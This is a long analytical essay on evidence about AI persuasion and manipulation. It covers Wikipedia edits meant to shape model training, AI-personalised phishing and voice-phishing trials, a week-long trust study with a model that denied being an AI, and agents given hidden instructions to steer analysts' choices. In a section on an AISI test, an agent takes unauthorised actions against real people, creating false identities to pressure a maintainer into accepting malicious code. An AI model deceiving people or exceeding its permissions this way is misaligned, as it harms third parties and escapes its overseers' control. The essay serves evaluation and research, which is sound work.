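The foundation does worry that agents could make misleading edits on a large scale in future. This is reasonable, because an agent that can change a citation tool's settings can presumably change an article too. The foundation also states that bots cause 65% of the most resource-consuming traffic on its projects, but this figure shouldn't be used to estimate how much of Wikipedia is AI-written. Traffic consists largely of programs reading and downloading pages, which doesn't change them.

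### Editing Wikipedia to change what chatbots say

Pro-Animal Wikipedians is a volunteer group that adds sourced facts about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, including those on McDonald's and the African Development Bank. In June 2026, three researchers published a study of whether the group's 125 edits to 115 pages influence language models. They ran three experiments on small versions of Llama.

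1. **Matching passages to questions.** Each text a model trains on slightly changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The researchers calculated how each of 72 passages would change the weights and compared this with the change that each of 170 questions would produce. A close match suggests that the passage helps the model with the question. Half of the passages were the group's additions, and the other half were different sections of the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, the additions made up 68% of the five closest matches, compared with 50% expected by chance. For other questions about the same organisations, such as how many stores Aldi has, the figure was about 50%.
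2. **Estimating the effect of removing a text.** The researchers gave a smaller model extra training on 118 texts from the group and 118 other Wikipedia texts. They then estimated how its performance on each question would change without any one of them. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential texts all came from the group, and this held in each of five training runs. For other questions, only about half did.
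3. **Training two versions.** One copy of the model trained on the group's texts and another on the unrelated ones. The first became better at predicting the group's wording. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, fell from 11.9 to 8.4, while the second copy's was 12.4.

The third result is unsurprising, because a model normally gets better at predicting the kind of text it has just trained on. The first two show that text about animal welfare influences a model more on questions about animal welfare than text about other subjects does. Other text on animal welfare, such as a company's press release about its hens, might have scored just as well. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test animal-welfare text by other writers for comparison, and that they measured how well models predict text rather than what a chatbot tells its users.

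They nevertheless conclude that the edits have already affected the largest commercial models, which goes well beyond the evidence. In the second experiment, the group's texts made up half of the extra training material. English Wikipedia has over 7.1 million articles, so 118 of them are about one in 60,000, and Wikipedia is only part of what a large model trains on. The researchers estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a large model. They argue that developers give Wikipedia extra weight, and that news stories and company reports reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. But a model could learn those facts without the edits if they are already widespread on the web.

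The researchers also have a stake in the conclusion. They present Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a practical, low-cost way to influence AI, and suggest expanding the campaign to several hundred edits. This is a reason to be wary of claims that go beyond their measurements, though not to doubt the measurements themselves. Even if the edits did change chatbots' answers, the study would be an example of people influencing models with facts they had chosen.

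A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a change without any new training. *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, a column in the political campaign trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, describes a test of this in the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey. The columnist's team rated the candidates' websites on criteria such as clarity and technical structure, and gave the Republican, Jack Ciattarelli, 74 points and the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, 66. But when the team asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do about healthcare, it cited none of his pages. Its sources included a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed Sherrill.

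This test was informal, reported few questions, and used the team's own scoring system. Still, it suggests that a well-made page has no effect on an AI's answer if the search doesn't return it. For someone who wants to influence such answers, getting a page into the search results may matter more than writing it persuasively. A Wikipedia article has an advantage because search engines already rank it highly, but anyone else can correct it.

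## Applying the test to social engineering

A fraudster's message usually reaches one person, who has to judge it alone, whereas a slanted sentence on Wikipedia is public and any stranger can correct it. CMS, the agency that runs the American health insurance program Medicare, has published an account of a caller who told an older woman that her new Medicare card was in the post. She was pleased, and when the caller asked her to confirm her number and address, she did. They chatted about her medication. Her husband then took the phone and gave his details too, before either of them became suspicious.

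The fraud worked without any change of opinion that a survey would have detected. The caller also didn't need AI, so anyone making a claim about AI and fraud has to specify what a model adds.

### What a fraudster needs

In the political experiments, the persuader argued for a position, and people often moved towards it even when they knew they were talking to an AI. Fraud, by contrast, depends mainly on a lie about identity, so it fails once the target learns who is really calling.

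Averages also matter less here, because one employee's lapse may be enough to let a fraudster into an organisation, whereas a campaign needs to move thousands of voters. The table gives the chance that at least one recipient clicks on a link in a scam email, assuming that recipients decide independently.

| Chance that each recipient clicks | 5 recipients | 20 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
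| 4% | 18% | 56% | 98% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 24% | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |

With 100 recipients, even a poor email almost always gets at least one click, so a more convincing one adds little. With five recipients, the best email is four times as likely to succeed as the worst. A model's persuasiveness therefore matters most when only a few people control what the fraudster wants. In practice, recipients aren't quite independent, because one who reports the email may protect the rest.

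### A phishing trial with 7,741 people

The three click rates in that table are close to those in the largest trial of personalised phishing, which means sending people fake emails to get them to click or reveal information. The trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), was part of compulsory security training for staff at a German university. Software collected public information about each person, and language models used it to write a personal email. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and other staff received one of two generic emails.

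| Email | Number delivered | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24.2% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the third row, which is the share of emails sent. The other rows use emails delivered, so the table does too.)

The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the lead researcher's institute, gives the effect as "three times as effective" in its summary line and 2.4 times in its text. Both figures are probably too high as estimates of what personalisation adds. Almost half of the staff had no public information online, so they could receive only generic emails, and may differ from colleagues who have a public profile. The researchers also sent generic emails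 to 600 randomly chosen people who had public information, and about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

The personalised emails had almost no advantage among the third of people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used fewer specific details when they had a lot of material.

The test conditions could have raised or lowered the click rates. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the researchers used small models that run on local hardware, so an attacker with a stronger model and unsuspecting targets might do better. The university had also set its spam filter to let all the emails through, which could have raised the rates, although in a separate check the filter caught only one of 3,949. The trial didn't measure how many people would have gone on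 to type in a password after clicking.

### Have models caught up with human experts?

In that trial, the human expert's success rate was more than twice the models' rate. Only 99 people received the expert's emails, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the expert's rate, about 17%, is well above the models' rate.

Other trials had different results. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, on Schneier on Security, describes an early trial with 112 people, in which 37% clicked on emails written by GPT-4 and 74% on emails that people had written using an expert method. Some of the same researchers ran a trial with 101 people in 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% clicked on personalised emails from human experts, and the same share on those from an AI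 system. The rate was 56% when humans helped the AI and 12% for the control emails.

The equal rates of 54% are weak evidence that the AI and the experts were equally good. If the four groups were similar in size, each had about 25 people, and the true difference could be more than 25 points in either direction. The paper came out in June 2026, but its results apply to models from 2024.

Companies that sell security training have larger samples and a reason to make the threat sound serious. According to SecurityWeek, one of them, Hoxhunt, found that AI-written phishing emails were 31% less effective than emails by its human experts in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. These percentages are relative, so if 10% of people click on a human's email, "24% more effective" means 12.4% click on the AI's.

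The trials may disagree because they used different models, experts and lures. Even within the German trial, the generic emails used different lures. The human-written one was about a password and the AI-written one was about a survey, so their similar click rates don't show that humans and AI write equally well.

Some researchers test emails without sending them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* found that people rated AI-personalised emails as less suspicious than a set of real phishing emails. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people chose which action they would take after reading an email. Their "click intention" is described there as a choice in a hypothetical survey, not an observed click. Someone asked to judge an email is already examining it, which a busy person at work may not do.

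### More convincing, or just cheaper?

AI can help a fraudster by making each attempt more likely to succeed or by making attempts cheaper. The German trial lets us separate the two. An AI-personalised email cost about $0.03. At an assumed rate of $60 an hour, seven minutes of an expert's work costs $7. Suppose a fraudster has $210 to spend.

| | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $7 | $0.03 |
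| Emails for $210 | 30 | 7,000 |
| Share who click | 24.2% | 10.4% |
| Clicks | about 7 | about 730 |
| Cost per click | $29 | $0.29 |

For the same money, the AI gets about 100 times as many clicks as the expert. It sends 233 times as many emails, but each is 43% as likely to get a click. Its advantage comes entirely from price, and it would rank below the expert on a test of persuasiveness.

The comparison with generic emails gives the opposite result. Sending a generic email to one more person costs almost nothing. The AI's email costs slightly more but is nearly twice as likely to get a click. Whether AI makes phishing "more convincing" or "cheaper" therefore depends on what the fraudster would have done without it.

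Making clicks 100 times cheaper doesn't mean 100 times as much fraud, because the fraudster needs 7,000 suitable targets and somebody still has to turn each click into money. If that takes $50 of human work per click, the total cost per click is about $79 with the expert and $50 with the AI, a ratio of 1.6. The AI's advantage would grow again if a model could do that work too.

### Older people and phone calls

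In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to take part in a study about email. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. Digital Watch's *Generative AI enables rapid phishing attacks on older users* presents this result as a sign of how easily criminals could exploit chatbots.

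The result shows that AI-written emails can get clicks from older people. But nobody in the trial received a human-written email, so the result can't show that AI made the emails more effective. The 11% is also a rate per person, and most people received more than one email. The rate per email was 4.5%, close to the rate for generic emails at the German university.

One of the people who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. An experiment that measured only whether he believed the scammer would have counted the scam as successful.

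The main evidence of people actually giving up information to an AI over the phone comes from *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), which tested voice phishing, or "vishing". An AI system phoned participants and tried to get sensitive information from them. It succeeded with 52% of participants overall, 77% of those the researchers had not warned about the risk, and 33% of those who had received the strongest warning.

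The information was fictitious, however. The researchers gave it to participants as part of a scenario because they could not ethically collect real secrets. Participants had nothing to lose by revealing an invented account number, so 77% probably overstates how often people would reveal a real one. The fall from 77% to 33% is more informative, because the stakes were equally low in every group. It suggests that warnings help, at least when people have just heard them.

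A larger experiment in 2026 gave Americans recordings or transcripts of AI scam calls and asked what they would do. About one in six said they would or might comply. This figure measures intention and includes people who were unsure.

### A week of friendship with a model

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could do the trust-building part of a romance or investment fraud. In a study supposedly about how people form relationships online, each participant texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. Participants believed both partners were people, but one was a university staff member and the other was a program, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would deny being an AI. Both partners kept the conversation platonic.

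The 22 people who finished the study trusted the model more than the human on the researchers' overall scale. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The difference was clearest for emotional trust and less certain for how reliable the partner seemed. Participants also sent the model between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one described it as a very good listener.

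On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, ten (46%) complied with the model and four (18%) with the human. Because the same people received both requests, the strength of this evidence depends on how many complied with both. The difference is statistically significant only if all four who complied with the human also complied with the model. If one of them refused the model, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the model recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the tool.

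The human partners, who were not fraudsters either, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues point out that real operators have months of practice and are often under threat, and they describe their human results as a conservative estimate of what a criminal group could achieve. They also stress that installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

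Others who cite the study can leave out these limits. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) reports the 46% and 18% figures and calls them "direct empirical evidence that generative AI already outperforms human operators". It would be more accurate to say that a model got more app installations than trained university staff did, among 22 volunteers who had agreed to chat every day. The result is still worrying, because the study is one of the few to measure an action at the end of a long deception.

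### What fraud gangs use models for

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside the compounds in South-East Asia where criminal syndicates run these frauds, often with trafficked workers. From late 2024 they asked 34 of these people about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies. None described a fraud that a model ran from start to finish. The insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because coerced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

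The gangs first used AI where it saved work. In one compound's division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust, mostly through scripted text. Senior staff took over when it was time to take the money, and the researchers expect them to keep that job even if models take on the rest. The researchers consider full automation of the earlier stages inevitable, but whether that forecast comes true depends on prices and police pressure as well as on how persuasive models become.

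We can't yet tell from official statistics how much of the damage is due to AI. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, an average of about $33,000 for each of some 147,000 victims. They also cite data from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, showing that older people's reports of impersonation scams with high losses more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. The figures rely on victims' reports, and victims rarely know whether a model wrote the messages. The period of the rise also includes nearly three years before ChatGPT existed.

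Estimates of how many scam emails are AI-written vary widely, even within one company's data. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* reports that the share was below 5% for most of 2025 and peaked at 56% in December. Attackers may have switched that fast, or a few large campaigns may have dominated the month. It is hard to tell from an email's text whether AI wrote it, so any such estimate depends heavily on how the emails are classified. AI-written emails could also make up a large share of scam emails without causing a large share of the losses.

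Developers know more about who wrote what, because they can see how an account used their model. Heiding and Lermen mention that OpenAI has reported disrupting over forty malicious networks, and that Anthropic has described similar work. Such reports can show that criminals used a particular model and what they asked it to do, but usually not whether the victims would have lost their money anyway. They also don't cover anyone who runs an open model privately.

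### The maintainer who refused

In all these cases, a person had decided to deceive someone, but not in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a test that AISI ran 122 times, in which AI agents using several models had to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

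In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this is evidence about propensity rather than capability. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. According to the technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real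 people.

We can learn little from this case about how persuasive the agent was. An agent with almost any success rate could be refused once, and the maintainer could examine the code as well as the messages. Projects where one overworked volunteer approves everything might be easier targets. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

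### What political persuasion can predict

The political experiments would have been a poor guide to the phishing trial. In the 19-model study, information about the person made a chatbot only slightly more persuasive, while at the German university personal details nearly doubled the click rate. Such details probably matter more in a phishing email because a correct fact about the recipient's work makes a false sender more believable. The sender also has only one message to convince the recipient, whereas a chatbot arguing about tax can respond to whatever the person types.

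The ranking of humans and models didn't carry over either. The models' lead over champion debaters had depended on their speed and the length of their messages. Since a phishing email is short and nobody watches it being written, a model can't use that advantage. (The weaker models in the phishing trial may be another reason.)

Long text relationships have more in common with the persuasion experiments, because a model can reply at any hour and for as long as the conversation lasts. Claude's success at raising small donations also supports this comparison, although the charity was real. Results from political conversations are therefore some evidence about the trust-building stage of a long fraud. They are much weaker evidence about a single email or a phone call to a help desk, and they can't show how many attempts a fraudster will make.

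The evidence still lacks a trial that follows an attempt through to the loss. For a single message or call, an authorised staff test like the one proposed earlier for help desks would be enough, if it used a current frontier model and also counted how many people report the attempt. A study of long relationships would need a few hundred volunteers, experienced human operators and a request that participants give up something, such as part of their fee.

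Measuring AI's share of real fraud is harder, but comparing countries with different languages might help. Gangs already use chatbots to write to victims in languages their workers don't speak. If this has increased fraud, losses should have grown faster since 2023 in countries whose languages few fraudsters know, such as Finland, than in English-speaking ones. A gap would not prove this, because countries differ in other ways, but the lack of one would make it harder to believe that AI translation has helped gangs reach new victims.

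## Applying the test to professionals who decide with an AI's help

A professional who consults an AI at work opened the program herself and wants its advice, so the AI doesn't have to reach a stranger or hide its identity, as a fraudster does. Suppose a health ministry asks one analyst whether to keep a cancer screening programme. She may discuss how to measure its benefits with nobody but her AI, and the answer will affect thousands of patients. "High stakes" fits this setting better than almost any other, and she is probably close to what the EU Code means by a high-stakes decision-maker. Exposure is also certain, because the analyst raises the question herself. In the eight-week chatbot experiment, the policy may hardly ever have come up.

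That is true only of professionals who use such tools. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 social scientists. Of those surveyed, 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, programs that write and run analysis code by themselves.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment on whether experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the details. The researchers asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to evaluate an advisory service for the farms of a fictional cooperative. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running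 on Claude Opus 4.8, and then recommended either extending the service to all the farms or dropping it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

To reach a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option that analyst's agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to make the best honest case for its option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, gives the results for each choice.

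| Choice | The two options | Share who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' productivity, adjusted for their differences, or compare how much it changed | 82% |
| Farms to cover | All members of the cooperative, or only those enrolled in the service | 81% |

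On average, analysts' choices matched their agents' positions 86% of the time. Had they ignored their agents, they would have matched about half the time. A coin flip set each agent's position, so neither the analysts' own tastes nor one option being better can explain the match, which means the agents' positions caused the choices.

Herdağdelen and colleagues also report the result as an effect of 72 percentage points. On average, an option's share was about 86% when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured its rival. This effect is the difference between two agents persuading in opposite directions, as are the ten points in the Canadian election experiment. Measured from an even split, one agent's effect is half as large, at 36 points.

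### The analysts who already had a view

In some decisions, analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for its option. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that they then switched in 60% of the decisions where the agent disagreed with them and in 6% of those where it agreed.

They are also percentages of a small number of decisions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions. That leaves at most about 46 of the 200 in which the analyst went first, and the agent would have disagreed in roughly half of those. So the 60% probably comes from about two dozen decisions, and the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%. The difference from 6% is still far too large to be chance.

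### The recommendation itself

The agents had less visible influence on the recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured extending or dropping the service. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured dropping it. In the main analysis the effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports a p-value of 0.037 for a simpler analysis and that both tests were one-tailed, meaning that they counted only chance results in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double both values, making neither significant. With about 25 people on each side, the margin of error is nearly 30 points, so the experiment can't rule out either a large effect or no effect.

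By that stage, the analysts had a number to guide them, and the board had said what number it wanted. But the earlier choices had helped produce the analysts' number. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' four assigned positions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst could therefore resist her agent's advice on the final question and still reach the answer that its earlier advice had made likely.

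### Who gets the credit

When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Mediafax and other news outlets reported this as only 15% admitting where their arguments came from, which makes the omission sound more like concealment than it was. An analyst explaining why she used yield per hectare will naturally talk about farming, and she may not think it relevant who suggested the measure.

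Still, an organisation can't rely on such explanations to find out how much an AI influenced a decision. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as the others. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused about what they had done. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) draws the same lesson for disclosure rules that ask people how much they relied on AI.

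### What fifty people can't settle

A sample of fifty people is large enough to establish a 72-point effect but too small to show who is immune to it. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a repost on a Chinese news site, reports that research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but experience could offer considerable protection without being detected in a sample this small. Nearly a third of the analysts had no more than two years' experience in analysis. All of them knew the methods but were new to farming, and a specialist in agriculture might have had firmer views on how to measure a farm's productivity.

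The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for the main result, but it is a reason for more caution about the borderline ones.

Press accounts also mention that analysts with an agent worked faster (a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90) and were less likely to make serious errors (3 of 50 did, compared with 6 of 11). But the analysts weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. The 11 without an agent had chosen to work that way, and Mediafax notes that they were less experienced on average.

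The most important limit is that the researchers deliberately used instructions to strengthen the agents' advocacy. The agents rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, though a colleague normally would. The 86% therefore measures capability, and an agent without such instructions may influence people less.

The experiment also harmed no one, because both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed her agent made no mistake, and no farm depended on the result. It provides most of the details that a claim about high-stakes decisions needs, but doesn't show how long the influence lasts or what damage it does.

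### When every team has the same adviser

An agent without hidden instructions isn't neutral either. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran one on the same task many times, it chose the same five options in 91% of the runs. The coin flips in the experiment ensured that different analysts got different advice, but in ordinary work, analysts who use the same model would mostly get the same advice.

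Suppose ten teams each have to choose between two equally good methods. If they choose independently, there is an 11% chance that at least eight will choose the same one. If they all consult the same agent and follow it 86% of the time, the chance is about 85%. An agent that pushed less hard than those in the experiment would produce less agreement. When eight of ten teams agree mostly because they use the same software, a minister would still reasonably take their agreement as strong evidence for their method. This harm could arise even if nobody intended it and no team did poor work.

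Herdağdelen and colleagues also worry about this in AI safety research, where agents already do some of the work that people are supposed to check. If reviewers of an agent's analysis have taken their standards from the agent, their approval adds little assurance.

It is hard to tell how many of these choices people leave to agents in ordinary work. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The four choices in the experiment were mostly planning decisions, so the 70% figure is the more relevant one. But it may overstate how much people decide, because a program classified the decisions by reading the sessions and may have counted a decision as the user's when she had only agreed to what the agent proposed. By that standard, the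 50 analysts would also have counted as making the decisions.

### Persuasion, deference or saving effort

The analysts may have followed their agents for any of three reasons. The agent's arguments may have convinced them, which is persuasion in the ordinary sense. They may have deferred to the agent because it is usually right, regardless of its arguments. Or they may have been saving effort, since the agent's option was ready to use and working through the alternative takes time.

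The experiment can't separate these three explanations, and the researchers leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like deference or saving effort. The cases in which analysts gave up a view they had already stated look more like persuasion, although they may also have agreed just to end the argument. Repeating the agent's reasons afterwards fits all three, because an analyst who went along without thinking would still need to give reasons in the report.

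Small changes to the experiment would help, because the three explanations predict different results.

| Change to the experiment | Persuasion | Deference | Saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends an option without giving reasons | Much smaller effect | Similar effect | Similar effect |
| The analyst has just seen the agent make several errors | Similar effect, if the arguments are as good | Smaller effect | Similar effect |
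| The agent has prepared both analyses, and choosing either takes one click | Similar effect | Similar effect | Much smaller effect |
| The analyst faces the same choice a month later without an agent | Some of the effect remains | Little remains | Little remains |

These predictions are simplified, since seeing errors would also make people read the arguments more critically. More than one explanation can be true at once, and how much each contributes probably differs between a tired analyst and one whose name will be on a public report.

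Some existing evidence resembles the second row. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people followed Claude less often after catching it in a false argument, but showed no such change with human persuaders. This suggests that part of Claude's influence came from its apparent reliability. Inc. Russia reports a Drexel University professor's explanation of how such trust builds up at work. An AI may perform well for months, and an employee learns that checking it rarely changes the result. When it does make a mistake, her employer still expects her to catch it.

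Saving effort must matter too, if only because people can't read everything. Inc. Russia also cites an estimate, from Anthropic's study of its own staff, that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read what their agents produce.

The distinction affects how to test for danger. If analysts mainly defer or save effort, a model's debate score would be a poor measure of how much it influences them, because a plain recommendation from a dull but reliable model would influence them nearly as much. A developer could then make its model less persuasive without making the analysts' decisions more independent. Arguments for both sides would help analysts convinced by a one-sided case more than those who skip to the recommendation.

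### Approving wrong answers

In the analyst experiment, the agents had to be honest and both options were reasonable. Other experiments have tested what happens when the AI is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw an AI's deliberately wrong suggestion, they were far less likely to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

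That last result is evidence that saving effort isn't the whole explanation, because people who were only saving effort should have tried harder for money. But money doesn't help someone who can't check the answer to a hard question. The participants also weren't professionals in their own field, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a doctor reading a scan or a lawyer checking a contract, who can draw on training and reference works.

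Researchers could measure the effect on these professionals using old cases with known outcomes. Doctors would get advice from an AI that was wrong in some randomly chosen cases. They would also have their usual reference works, and a colleague's second opinion where the hospital normally requires one. Researchers would record the treatment the doctors finally ordered rather than their first impression, because the colleague may catch the error.

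KIberblick points out that ordinary review, which is designed to find errors, will miss a one-sided choice between two acceptable methods. It suggests that people write down which way they lean before they consult an agent, then ask for the best case for the other side. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the expert's view first. These habits take little effort, but the experiment didn't test them. Writing down a view first may not help much, because analysts who had already stated one gave it up in about 60% of the cases where their agent disagreed.

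## Judging a developer's statement about its own model

A ministry that gives its analysts an AI usually can't test it on fifty people first, so it relies on what the developer has published. The developer may write that the model has not reached the developer's threshold for manipulation. This claim is about what the model can do without safeguards, which Google DeepMind calls inherent risk, so it can be true of a model that has no safeguards against manipulation. The developer may instead write that the residual risk, meaning the risk left once safeguards are in place, is acceptable. That can be true of a highly manipulative model if its safeguards work.

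### What "acceptable" can rest on

Google DeepMind's framework treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable without further argument. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, before releasing the model widely. The company considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have misused similar models, and what other public models can already do. It reasons that a new release adds little risk if a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards.

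Counting only the risk a model adds to those already available is sensible for a single release, because a fraudster refused by one chatbot can use another. But if three developers all reason this way, each can call its own contribution small while the fraudster has three capable models to choose from. When a developer calls a risk "acceptable", readers should therefore check whether that judgment depends on the developer's own safeguards or on the weakness of other developers' safeguards.

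Google DeepMind can also change its alert thresholds, which should give early warning. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the main threshold. If it concludes that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, it may update the alert threshold. That could be justified if the first alert level was a guess. But the framework gives no figure for the level, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the level has changed. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

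### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of such a test. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India).

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In the investment task, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. All participants gave a first answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. One group talked to a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal with manipulative tactics, such as false urgency or appeals to guilt. Another talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was not instructed to use those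 tactics and was told not to deceive. The third group read information cards instead. Afterwards, everyone answered again and had two chances to act.

One action was free, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser. The other required part of a bonus, which participants could donate to a campaign group, stake on their investment or exchange for a trial of the supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers explained this at the end.

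The table shows where the model did better than the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Reversed a view | Free action | Action that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions | Both versions | Both versions | No clear difference |
| Investment | Both versions, especially the one told to manipulate | Both versions | No clear difference | Both versions |
| Health | No; the version not told to manipulate did worse | Only the version told to manipulate | No clear difference | No clear difference |

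Each participant's cards also favoured only one option, so the experiment compares two attempts to persuade, and "no clear difference" doesn't mean that the model had no effect. In the health studies, the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to its built-in safeguards.

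The results also varied by country. They differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, but not in most comparisons between Britain and the United States. A conclusion based only on British volunteers would be a poor guide to the risk in India.

In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, yet the two changed people's views about equally well. Conversations that appealed to fear or guilt tended to have less effect than others, while those that maligned some group tended to have more. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Still, a developer that only counts manipulative phrases could miss a model that persuades without them.

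The 8.8% is also not the rate for ordinary users, because even that version of the model had a hidden goal.

### From an experiment to a verdict

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread because the same ratio can describe a large or a small difference. The odds of an event are the share of people who do it divided by the share who don't. Suppose 20% of card readers reverse their view and 33% of the model's users do, a difference of 13 people in every hundred. Their odds are about 0.25 and 0.5, so the odds ratio is 2. If only 2% and 4% reverse their view, the odds ratio is again about 2, but the difference is two people in every hundred. The study's appendix includes the underlying counts, so a reader can work out how large the difference was. The study also counts a person who moves from 49 to 51 as having reversed their view.

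A reader then needs to know what the developer compared the model with, which contexts it tested and what result would have counted as failing. The study reports the first two for its own experiments. It prints the text of the cards, and it describes policy, finance and health as high-stakes domains. Those domains are serious, but participants could lose only a small bonus, so their decisions in the study were not high-stakes. The researchers acknowledge that they could not ethically cause real harm.

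The study leaves out mental health, companionship and romance. It also tests only manipulation by the model, not people's use of it to write deceptive material. So even a perfect score would not show that Gemini can't help with phishing, although the framework's phrase "interactions with the model" may not cover phishing either.

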